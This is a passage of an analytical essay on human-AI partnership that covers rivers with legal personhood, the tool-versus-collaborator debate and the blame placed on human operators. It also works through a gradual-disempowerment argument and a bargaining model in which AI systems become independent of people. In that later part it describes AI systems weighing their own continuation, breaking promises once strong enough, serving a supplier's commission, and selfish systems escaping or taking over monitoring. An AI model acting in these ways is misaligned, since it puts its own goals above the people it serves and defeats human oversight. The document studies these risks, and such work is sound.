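These writers make three claims that need different evidence: that intelligence is not limited to humans, that AI can reveal what other species do and need, and that decisions should take nature into account.

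The claim that intelligence is not limited to humans is the easiest to accept, but less follows from it than Bridle and Afeyan suggest. If solving problems were enough to earn a say in decisions, the flu virus would be entitled to a say in decisions about vaccines. People eradicated smallpox without asking whether its lineage had learned anything. Something counts as a party to a decision if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. A whale has interests because it can suffer, and it would have them even if its codas turned out to be as simple as people once thought.

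The whale research supports only half of the claim that AI can reveal what other species do and need. It shows a good deal about what whales do, but nothing yet about what they need. People already know some of those needs without translation, such as avoiding collisions with ships. Machine analysis may eventually make a real contribution by identifying needs that nobody suspected.

Whether nature should count in decisions is a question of values that neither biology nor software can settle. Someone who thinks a river matters only because people and animals depend on it can still want strong protection for it. Kite would instead give the river standing as a relative. The disagreement matters when protecting the river would not benefit any person or animal that depends on it.

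### A partner that cannot refuse

Even if a river matters a great deal, the word "partner" is hard to apply to it, because a river cannot turn down a bad deal or walk away as a human partner can.

Kish, in *Co-Humanism in the Bio-intelligent Age*, accepts the idea of polyintelligence but denies that its three partners are equal. Machines adapt quickly and people weigh values, while living systems impose limits that people can override for a time with fossil fuels or long supply chains but can't abolish. Kish concludes that nature alone has "veto power". He wants designers to accept spare capacity, regional production and slower growth wherever efficiency makes a system fragile.

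"Veto" is a misleading word for this, because a veto is used before the harm occurs. Nothing in nature prevented the last profitable catch of cod off Newfoundland, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992 only after the stock had collapsed. Fishing communities lost their living in the closure, including people who had never decided how much to catch. Kish partly recognises this when he writes that corrections arrive late and then all at once, and he calls nature a causal authority rather than a moral one. His argument gives people a strong reason to plan around ecological limits, but they can do that without treating nature as a partner.

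It is also unclear what nature would gain. Mutualism has to leave both parties better off, but most of the benefits Afeyan lists, such as new medicines and hardier crops, go to people. One Flagship company, Inari, edits the genes of corn, wheat and soybeans. That continues domestication with better tools, although crops that need fewer inputs could also spare some land and water.

Any gains from AI must be weighed against the resources used to run it. Data centres need huge amounts of electricity, and some also use large volumes of water for cooling. The amounts depend on the location and the equipment. Evaporative cooling often saves electricity but uses more water, so a design that suits a wet region may be a bad choice in a dry one.

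Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, has become a centre for data centres, though Chile has had a decade of severe drought. The Independent's *A chatbot entirely powered by humans, not artificial intelligence?* describes how about 50 residents spent 12 hours answering a chatbot's requests themselves to draw attention to the water used by casual AI requests. The organisers counted more than 25,000 requests. One person asked for a picture of a sloth in the snow and got a pencil drawing about ten minutes later. Google, which has run a data centre in Quilicura since 2015, calls it the most energy-efficient in Latin America and points to its spending on wetlands and irrigation nearby. The company has also faced a court challenge over water at another project near Santiago.

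Afeyan's letter doesn't mention the electricity or water that AI uses. He names more than a dozen companies his firm founded as examples of polyintelligence, and he urges that governance choices not hold AI back from enabling it. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it.

### The Whanganui River

Supporters of a partnership with nature can point to law to argue that a partner doesn't need a voice to refuse. Companies and young children have rights that other people exercise for them, and The Earthly's *Rivers are the arteries of our planet* compares rivers to them. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River rights of this kind in 2017, after more than 140 years of advocacy by Whanganui Māori.

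New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the Whanganui River a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea. Two guardians act in its name and must serve its interests. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the nominators appoint both jointly. The country's Auditor-General audits the guardians.

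When a decision under certain laws affects the river, officials must take the river's status into account and explain in writing how they did so. But Parliament left the final decision to them, and the guardians' power to refuse depends on the proposed activity.

| What someone wants to do | What the guardians can do |
|---|---|
| Take, dam or divert water, or discharge into it | They cannot withhold consent, but the authority may treat them as an affected party |
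| Use the parts of the riverbed that the river owns | They may have the right to withhold consent |
| Sell those parts of the riverbed | Neither they nor anyone else may sell |
| Transfer privately owned riverbed to the river | They and the owner must both agree in writing |
| Continue under an existing permit or property right | They cannot stop it |

So two people can refuse some things on the river's behalf, but not the use of its water. A group of up to 17 members draws up a strategy for the river, and it includes iwi, councils, conservation and tourism interests, and Genesis Energy, an electricity company.

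The river's interests aren't separate from people's, either. Parliament defined the river's "health and well-being" to include social, cultural and economic well-being, and the same law records the Crown's apology to Whanganui Iwi and settles their historical claims. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that in such arrangements the physical river remains an object in law, while its human custodians form the legal person. It traces their special rights and duties to a long cultural relationship with the river. On this reading, the law gives particular people power because of their duties to the river, which may be the most practical way to write kinship into a statute.

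Spain's Mar Menor lagoon also has legal standing. The World Economic Forum's *Why local governments are tuning in to nature's voices in public consultations* (2025) reports that this enabled lawsuits against farms that polluted the lagoon, leading to €2 million in fines. But courts can overturn legal standing, as India's Supreme Court did when it reversed a ruling that had made the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons.

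Whales may be the next to gain legal personhood. KALW's *New Zealand landmark bill seeks personhood for whales* (2026) discusses a proposed law and points listeners to an article on whether AI's decoding of whale communication could be a turning point for their rights. Such decoding might win whales public sympathy, but the Whanganui River became a legal person without it.

### Software that speaks for nature

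A few groups have built AI systems to speak for a species or a place, but so far these systems have only given advice. Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026), in *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, used a large language model to represent the Tagus Estuary in Portugal. They gave it ecological data and told it to put ecological concerns first. Participants chose a site for an imaginary university campus with advice either from this assistant or from one that put people first.

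The nature-centred assistant did not significantly change which sites people chose, according to *Can AI Speak for Nature?*, a summary by the researchers' institute, ITI. But it did lead them to say more about environmental effects when they justified their choice. They may have thought harder, or the assistant may have given them better reasons for what they would have chosen anyway.

The *More-than-Human Policy Reader* comes closer to real decisions. It uses a language model to read the environmental assessments that developers submit before building and compare them with records of local species. Its makers intend it to supplement expert assessment, not replace it. Another project, Nature Perspectives, lets people talk with animals and plants, often by scanning a QR code in a museum. According to Participedia, it has also created voices for a rock and a particle of light. A language model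 can evidently speak fluently for things that have no needs, so speaking fluently for an estuary is no evidence that it understands the estuary's needs correctly.

People who speak for nature have had similarly modest effects. In Wales, a public body tried out a human "Nature Guardian", and the change in its discussions was "subtle and uneven – but real", according to a finding quoted by the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. Infostart's *Megszólalt a nyírfa, panaszkodott a folyó* (2026) reports that 38 residents met in Oppdal, Norway, to speak for local species. Phoebe Tickell, who developed the format, said imperfect representation was better than none, but that such councils would fail if they were only for show. She wants them to have real decision-making powers.

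Such powers would make it more important who speaks for nature. At Oppdal, the person representing the birch worried that there were too many birches. Species compete, so anyone who speaks for "nature" has to decide which to favour, and gains power by doing so, much like someone who selects the options. The public knows who nominated the Whanganui River's guardians and what the law requires of them, but a chatbot's developer may have settled these questions privately by choosing its data and writing its instructions.

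In *After The Human*, Taylor goes further and asks why anyone should align a superintelligence with human values when those values are destroying the Earth. But someone would still have to choose the replacement values, and if the machine chose them, power would go to the machine rather than to the Earth.

Today's models may not be reliable advocates anyway. Trellis' *Algorithmic greenwashing* warns that AI tools trained on companies' sustainability reports tend to repeat the reports' vague, reassuring language. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) cautions that a model which makes ecologically sound choices when nothing is at stake may abandon them under pressure, for example if it has to meet a quota or is threatened with shutdown. The paper examines training models to prefer outcomes that are good for people, the living world and the AI system's own continued capability. A model with that training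 would also weigh its own interests, unlike the Whanganui guardians, who have to act in the river's.

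## The case for treating machines as tools

Supporters of the tool view accept that AI can do things no earlier tool could. They object to calling it a partner, because partners can hold each other responsible for what they do together, and nobody can hold a machine responsible in that way.

Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, make an argument that runs in three steps:

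1. Collaborators have similar status. Each can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility to a comparable degree.
2. AI systems are products that companies design, and they lack this status. A system may have a lot of freedom in how it reaches a goal, but at least one human always chooses the goal.
3. Calling such a product a collaborator therefore misleads people about what they are dealing with and who answers for it.

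The person who sets a machine's goal may want something different from the person who uses it. Robbins and colleagues argue that workplace AI mostly extends capital rather than labour, because the employer will usually own the AI "co-worker". Suppose a call centre gives its staff an AI "teammate". A new employee asks it to explain the refund rules for the third time and admits that she has been guessing. A human colleague might not tell anyone, but the software keeps a log that her manager can read. She might have been more careful if the company had introduced it as company software.

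### What the name changes

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" also leads to worse designs. In a remark quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), he says it seems to encourage designers to imitate human abilities rather than use what computers do differently. He prefers "supertools", which do more for people while leaving them in control. Tong treats this as a mature form of Engelbart's idea of augmentation.

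An agent designed as a teammate chats with the man buying a washing machine and recommends three machines. A supertool might show him all 400 in a table that he can sort by price or length of guarantee, with a list of the shops it did not search. That would remove much of the agent's agenda control, but he would have to do more of the work he wanted to avoid.

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects that the word "collaboration" gives machines credit for work that people did, often in poorer countries. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025), David Nemer and André Sobal argue that supposedly autonomous systems depend on crowdworkers and content moderators, whose labour gives the systems their data and much of their usefulness. Calling a chatbot a tool doesn't reveal these workers either, but it doesn't present the chatbot as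 a colleague who did the work alone.

There is some evidence that such names affect users. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) found that the metaphor people heard for an AI agent before using it shaped their expectations, which in turn affected how they judged the agent afterwards. This doesn't show that "tool" gives people more accurate expectations than "teammate".

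### The Vatican's version

The Catholic Church bases a similar position on its theory of what a person is. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments, holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. In the Church's view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person and develops through a body, relationships and a history of moral choices. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they mean only that it produces suitable responses, however it arrives at them. The note also calls AI "an extension of human power", a phrase the US bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes in *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*.

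Someone who doesn't believe in souls can reject this account of thinking and still accept the conclusion about responsibility. The note acknowledges that AI makes "certain choices autonomously" and cites this as a reason to worry about who is responsible. That worry would remain even if a machine could think, because a thinking machine might still be unable to compensate anyone it harmed.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, a papal letter that carries more authority than the note. He signed it on May 15, 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). The Tablet's *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'* quotes one sentence from it: "Technology is not simply a tool." The pope was warning against letting efficiency, control and profit decide everything, not claiming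 that machines are agents, though out of context the sentence sounds like a retreat from the earlier position.

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls technology "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, the encyclical's section on AI, he insists that human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", must always determine how people use such innovations and where the limits lie. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he declared it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. This ban doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is.

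### Four kinds of interaction

In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) try to separate the different meanings of "partner." They ask whether the machine shares a goal with the human, and whether people have fully anticipated what it will do.

| Kind of interaction | Goal | What the machine may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Each side pursues its own | People define it fully or partly | A virus scanner pauses when the user needs the computer's memory |
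| Collaboration | Shared, and set by a human | People anticipate all of it | A warehouse robot follows a programmed route to bring shelves to a packer |
| Cooperation | Shared, and set by a human | People do not anticipate all of it | A rover finds its own way across an unknown planet |
| Social partnership | Shared by conscious beings with their own interest in it | Each can act intentionally | Two friends open a restaurant |

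In a thought experiment, a solar-powered rover keeps driving in wavy lines through the shadow of a mountain. When scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that the route is not optimal, and they let it continue on its own path. Months later, they discover unknown energy fields that would have drained the rover in the sunlit area. The rover found something its designers could not have programmed it to find, but only the scientists understood what it meant.

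Schmidt and Loidolt accept collaboration and cooperation as weak forms of partnership, but they add that even a cooperating machine remains a tool for human purposes. They reserve the strong form for beings that others can treat as ends in themselves, which matter apart from their usefulness. Robbins and colleagues use "collaboration" for something much closer to this strong form, so the two papers disagree less than their vocabulary suggests.

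The agent that buys a washing machine falls under cooperation, because the man sets the goal but cannot predict which shops it will visit or how it will weigh the reviews. It shares his goal only in the sense that it keeps track of what he asked for and acts to bring it about. It has no interest in whether his clothes get clean, and it may also serve its supplier's goal of earning a commission.

Mutual commitment is harder to assess, partly because Schmidt and Loidolt are inconsistent about it. At one point they write that human-machine collaboration and cooperation lack joint commitments. Later they write that collaboration requires them, and that a machine can represent them as information. Both statements make sense if "commitment" has a weak and a strong meaning. The agent can store the man's $700 limit and act on it, which is commitment in the weak sense, but it hasn't promised him anything,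 as the strong sense requires. If it spends $750, it has malfunctioned or followed a bad instruction, whereas a friend who did the same with his money would have let him down.

For this reason, Schmidt and Loidolt prefer to speak of a machine's "reliability" and reserve "trust" for people. Reliability can be measured, for example by counting how often the agent stays within the limit. Trust also involves a belief about the other party's intentions, and a friendly voice can lead a user to form that belief about a machine that has no intentions.

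The tool view depends on answerability, though they don't list it among their conditions. To answer for a decision, someone has to be able to explain it, accept blame for it and help put it right. An agent can generate an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how it made the choice. It has no money to refund the man and loses nothing if he complains. Somebody else will have to pay, and calling the agent a tool suggests that whoever was using it should.

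### Who takes the blame

Blaming the user is fair when the user has control. If a carpenter saws a crooked line, nobody blames the saw. But a person who works with an automated system may have far less control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

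One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident much worse. The operators made a serious mistake, but the people who designed the panel and the training had helped cause it.

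The loan officer could end up in the same position. If a newspaper finds out that the bank refuses loans to reliable tenants, the bank can point out that the officer approved every refusal. Yet he didn't know that the software left out rent payments, and he had little time to ask. It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to the power each person had over the decision.

| Power over the decision | Who held it | What they should answer for |
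|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The manager who chose the 14% limit | How much risk the bank accepts |
| Determining what counts | Whoever left rent out of the record | Mistakes that follow from the missing data |
| Choosing | The loan officer | Warning signs that he could see and had time to check |
| Overturning the choice | The officer, within limits his manager sets | Using that power, or making it impossible to use |

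This doesn't excuse the officer completely. If the screen had shown that rent was missing and he had approved the refusal anyway, he would deserve part of the blame. Even when several people share responsibility, the applicant shouldn't have to find the right one. She needs the bank to correct the mistake, and the bank can work out afterwards who made it.

A user and an AI agent can each make a choice that looks reasonable on its own and still cause a loss together. Suppose an agent buys a cheap, non-refundable plane ticket for a meeting, as its user asked. The user doesn't know about the purchase and moves the meeting to another day. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that people should therefore judge the joint activity as a whole, including how well its design lets each side monitor the other. Here the company behind the agent could have prevented the loss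 by making the agent tell the user about the purchase. A designer can follow this advice without thinking of the agent as a partner, even though the paper's title describes people and agents as collaborating.

Telling users that they are responsible may not be enough. The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished the legal duty to repair damage and punishment for moral wrongs from a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions will affect oneself and others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* uses this distinction to argue that companies' rules for responsible AI mostly neglect this sense, and that automation can weaken it.

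Two studies examined what leads drivers to take back control from a self-driving system. In the first, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation, so they would have been less prepared to take over. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when operating such a vehicle, but their sense of agency, the feeling that they controlled what happened, had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

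The study measured an intention, so the result doesn't show what the same people would do on a road. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove there is none. Still, the result suggests that a company can't rely on drivers to step in just because they agree the car is their responsibility. A driver who has stopped watching the road is badly placed to prevent a crash, even if they accept the blame for it.

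### How well the argument holds up

The claim that collaborators must have similar status is too strong. Schmidt and Loidolt point out that people also work in partnership with children and animals. A sheepdog cannot bear moral responsibility, and the shepherd answers for it if it bites a walker, but he misleads nobody when he calls the dog his partner. Robbins and colleagues could reply that the dog has interests of its own, so the shepherd owes it food and rest. Having interests may be a better test for a partner than having similar status. Schmidt and Loidolt don't rule out that a machine could pass this test one day, but they think the necessary technology is not yet in sight.

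Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, agree that AI lacks consciousness and intentions, but they think it can still belong to a team because of what it contributes. One of their examples is a digital brainstorming agent they designed to match the tone and length of a typical person's suggestions. They also cite a study in which people contributed less when such agents assisted them. Free-riding is a familiar problem in human teams, so a manager who thinks of the agent as a team member may be quicker to notice it.

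Contribution alone is a weak test of team membership, however. A spreadsheet contributes a great deal to a budget, but few people would call it a colleague. Even if a team counts its AI system as a member, its human members will have to answer for any bad idea they adopt from it. Richter and Schwabe themselves want rules that keep AI-driven decisions accountable. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a paper on AI-generated art, describes AI as a possible "co-creative partner" but leaves accountability mainly with the human. Many people who would not call AI a tool therefore still accept the tool view's most important conclusion, that accountability stays with people.

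The claim that AI systems lack the status of a human collaborator holds, at least with respect to answerability, but the word "tool" fits today's agents badly. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agents that mostly receive their final goals from people but choose the smaller goals and plans themselves. A passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, but the car has to choose the turns, and it has no time to consult anyone when a child runs into the road. Much of the car's usefulness comes from decisions the passenger doesn't control.

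More freedom can also make a machine better at its task. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. This is a problem for Shneiderman, because keeping people in control may sometimes mean accepting a worse machine. But giving up control is unusually safe in chess, since the rules limit every move and anyone can see who won.

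Outside a game, people often care about the means as much as the goal. Someone who asks an agent to cut the heating bill might be happy if it finds a cheaper supplier but furious if it turns off the heating while a baby is asleep. A person can therefore choose the goal and still have little control over what happens. This doesn't refute Robbins and colleagues, who already allow for machines that choose their own means.

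Whether calling an AI a "collaborator" misleads people depends on what they know and who chose the word. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) defends "strategic anthropomorphism", in which a designer treats AI components as characters, such as a critic who attacks the design. It argues that this can produce deeper criticism than treating them as tools. A lawyer can likewise rehearse a cross-examination with a colleague who plays the witness, without forgetting who the colleague is. The call-centre employee is in a different position, because her employer chose the pretence and benefits if she forgets it is one.

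Calling an AI agent a tool can also mislead people, because the company that runs it can change how it behaves overnight, whereas a company that sells a hammer has no say in how the buyer uses it. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents, and compare them instead with earlier systems that transformed how people handle information, such as markets. People use markets every day without owning them, and others can profit from how they work. This comparison allows for the interests of whoever runs the system, which are easy to forget when a user thinks of an agent as "my tool".

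Robbins and colleagues avoid this mistake by recognising that the person who sets a machine's goals may not be the one who uses it. The loan software is a tool, but it belongs to the bank, which uses it partly to steer the loan officer.

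## The case that the partnership will stop benefiting people

The bank in the loan example needs its loan officer and customers who earn enough to repay, which gives both some influence over the bank even though neither owns it. Some writers think people's influence over companies and governments comes largely from being needed in this way. If AI could meet those needs instead, the partnership might continue but stop benefiting people.

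### Losing influence without a takeover

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to see one's situation accurately, judge by one's own values or affect outcomes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it could happen to nearly everyone without a hostile act by any machine. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

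A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because she has earned some pay herself. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of national output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, since a company that insists on close human supervision may lose out to one that doesn't. The problem may not show up early in wages. In a simplified projection in their paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

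A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, and an automated force would remove that check.

Cultures depend on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm any ideology can do. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a ruinous ideology in circulation even if it had no human followers.

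In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or public payments, but a growing part of the economy no longer responds to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would ease the financial problem but could worsen the loss of power, because people would become dependent on the state just as it stopped needing them.

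### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out how people would respond. Every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the loss of influence worse, but in a real society lay-offs can also lead to protests, and protests to laws that slow the lay-offs. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and American screenwriters' demands for protective rules in 2023. Many workers whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the machine-breakers did.

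The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and social security than the United States, and China's government controls its economy more tightly. Jedlička therefore expects the speed and results of AI's spread to vary by country, and doubts that a single loss of influence would affect the whole world.

The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations. A technological singularity would be a threshold, such as runaway improvement in AI, after which everything changes. Jedlička argues that people may react so strongly to the prospect that they redirect AI before it reaches that threshold. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI will disempower people could instead lead them to prevent it.

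The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but mostly to suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict and stop it. Their account of lobbying is a better answer, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and opinions. Jedlička makes resistance look likely but doesn't show that it would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, that his framework is not a complete predictive model, and that the gradual scenario could run for a long time before anything interrupted it.

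Timing may matter more than either paper suggests. A strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance relies on the same dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

### Bargaining with a stronger partner

Leverage over another party is the ability to harm it or withhold something it needs. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how people would fare as their leverage over AI declined.

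The model depends on the difference between being better off than with no deal and being better off than before. For example, a family earns $40,000 a year from its farm. A company buys all the surrounding land, including the only road, and offers the family $25,000 a year to grow crops for it. If the family refuses, it can't get its harvest to market and will earn $10,000. If it accepts, both sides do better than they would with no deal, but the family earns $15,000 a year less than it did before the company arrived.

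The $40,000 is the family's no-interaction baseline, which for humanity is how people fared before AI. The $10,000 is the family's disagreement point, which is what a party gets if bargaining fails. A relationship is a mutualism only if it leaves people above the baseline, but bargaining guarantees them no more than the disagreement point. A peaceful arrangement that everyone accepts can therefore still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

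This applies whenever the division of resources depends on what each side would get if they stopped cooperating, even if nobody actually negotiates. Mohseni uses "preferences" to summarise how an AI behaves, without making any claim about its inner life.

### When exchange can work

In the model, people receive a share *x* of one unit of resources and the AI keeps the rest. The values in the table are examples, and the calculations that use them do not come from Mohseni's paper.

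| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | How much people can do with each unit of resources, compared with 1 before AI | 5 |
| x_h | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI | 0.2 |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going | 0.1 |
| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people | 0 to 1 |
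| κ | The AI's capability, or how much it achieves towards its goal per unit of resources | 10, later 100 |
| α | The AI's alignment, or the weight it gives to people's welfare | 0 at first |

Mohseni's formula for people's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive, they need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as before. In general, the share they need is x_h = 1/s.

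Take an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Without them it keeps every resource but only a fraction θ of its productivity, so it achieves κθ. If it gives people a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it achieves κ(1 − x). It gains from the arrangement only if *x* is below 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is above x_h, and they can do their part only if *x* is at least x̄. A share that meets all these conditions exists only if

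θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

In the example, the limit is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose θ is 0.5 and κ is 10. The AI then achieves 5 alone and 7 if it gives people 30% of the resources. People's welfare rises from 0.63 to 0.78, so both sides benefit.

Now suppose θ is 0.85, so the AI achieves 8.5 alone. It won't give people the 20% they need, because that would leave it with only 8. It would still give them 10%, because their work would bring it up to 9. At that share, people's welfare is 0.39. They would accept if a breakdown in bargaining would halve their old welfare to 0.32. Like the farm family, they would cooperate willingly and be worse off than before AI.

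Capability cancels out of the condition because κ multiplies equally what the AI achieves with people and what it achieves without them. A far more capable AI that needed people just as much would have just as good a reason to benefit them. The danger in the model comes from the AI's independence from people, though Mohseni assumes that this independence will grow with capability.

An AI that depends completely on people might still give them little in return. At θ = 0 it achieves nothing alone, so nearly any deal is better for it than none. But if it holds almost all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait longer or act faster, it will give people only the 10% that keeps them working. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's quantities. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but without alignment the actual deal benefited both in only 37%.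 These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

People can also get leverage by making conflict damaging to the AI. Suppose they could destroy 5 units of what the AI achieves. That is 50% of what an AI with κ = 10 could produce, but 5% for one with κ = 100. Once the AI needs nothing from people, the threatened loss must exceed the fraction x_h, which is 20% here, to keep people at their old standard of living. The threat would therefore work against the weaker AI but not the stronger one. Even where it worked, the relationship would not be a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

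### How much an AI would have to care

When θ reaches 1, people contribute nothing that the AI can't do for itself, so only its concern for them can keep them at their old standard of living. The model gives a weight of α to people's welfare and 1 − α to the AI's own goal. At κ = 10, giving people the 20% they need lowers the AI's achievement by 2 units and gives them welfare of 0.632. The AI benefits overall only if 0.632α is greater than 2(1 − α), which requires an α above 0.76.

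Mohseni's general lower bound on α is κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632). At κ = 100 it rises to 0.97, because the same 20% now amounts to 20 units for the AI. If the AI also holds all the bargaining power, the requirements are 0.84 and 0.98. These values depend on the units in which the model measures the two sides' gains, so an α of 0.97 does not mean that an AI is 97% safe. The important result is that the bound approaches 1 as capability grows.

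The lower bound approaches 1 only if the AI's use for resources grows faster than people's ability to live well on less. Suppose s rises as fast as κ, so that s is 50 when κ is 100. People then need only 2% of the resources, so leaving them that share again means the AI gives up 2 units, and the lower bound stays at 0.76. Mohseni doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking, since they will always require some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount.

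Nobody knows whether advanced AI will have open-ended goals, but this strongly affects how much it would need to share people's values. Mohseni reran the 16,384 combinations on the assumption that extra capability does not make resources more valuable to the AI. None required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with 42% under the original assumption. Zeng and colleagues hoped that people and a superintelligence would come to share values. By Mohseni's analysis, a moderate amount of sharing might be enough for an AI whose goals can be satisfied, but far too little for one with open-ended goals.

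Competition between AI systems may also eliminate those that show concern for people. A system that leaves people 20% of its resources has less to grow with than a selfish one that leaves them nothing. In the model, selfish systems spread unless penalties outweigh this advantage. If monitors catch 80% of the selfish systems and take half the resources of each one caught, the average loss is 40%, and selfish systems die out. If monitors catch only 30%, the average loss is 15%, which is less than the 20% other systems give to people, so selfish systems spread.

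Using AI systems as monitors adds the risk that selfish systems will end up doing the monitoring. If detection falls in proportion to their share of the population, even the stricter regime fails once that share reaches half. Mohseni also counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a bad model or a customer abandons it, so competition among AI systems need not resemble evolution in the wild.

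People could avoid the problem by halting the change while they still can. An AI might benefit from promising them generous terms later in exchange for permission to become more capable, but they have little reason to believe it, because the AI will be strong enough to break the promise by the time it falls due. They may therefore stop a development that would have benefited both sides. Mohseni recommends making binding commitments early, while people can still walk away, though it is hard to design one that would constrain an AI able to outthink whoever enforces it.

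### Who keeps the leverage

The argument so far has assumed that people bargain as one party, which they rarely do. Suppose an AI company can't run its data centres without technicians, and ten towns have equally good ones. The towns undercut each other until the pay is barely better than refusing the work. The company still needs technicians, but no town has leverage because the company can hire from another. A union of all ten towns could demand much more, and so could the only manufacturer of a part that every data centre uses.

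Mohseni proves a general version of this result, in which an AI gives people what their cooperation is worth only if it can't get the same cooperation elsewhere. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips may keep its leverage over AI for a long time, but that leverage belongs to the government, not to people in general.

In one calculation, 5% of the population controls the input that AI needs. To stay above their pre-AI standard of living, this elite needs no alignment until θ passes 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment level (α) of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The difference arises because Mohseni assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining power and lose more if bargaining fails. With the elite's values for both, ordinary people would also need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The assumptions are plausible for people who can easily replace one another, but the calculation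 does not test them.

Even if people are better off on average, most may still be worse off, depending on how the elite treats them. In the model's terms, this is another question of alignment, here between the elite and everyone else.

### Objections and answers

Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) makes the best-known economic case that people will stay useful. Suppose an AI system could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor could produce $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. It makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave medicine to the human doctor, even though she produces a fifth as much value at it as the AI would. Economists call this comparative advantage. The argument holds however good AI gets, as long as something limits the supply of AI but not of people, such as a shortage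 of computing power.

Comparative advantage gives the doctor work, but it doesn't guarantee that she can live on what it pays. If demand from AI raised food and energy prices until she needed $300 for every hour she worked, $200 an hour would not be enough. Mohseni expresses the same point as a condition, that the value people add (1 − θ) must exceed the share they need (x_h). Mohseni also notes that other doctors could undercut the doctor in this example.

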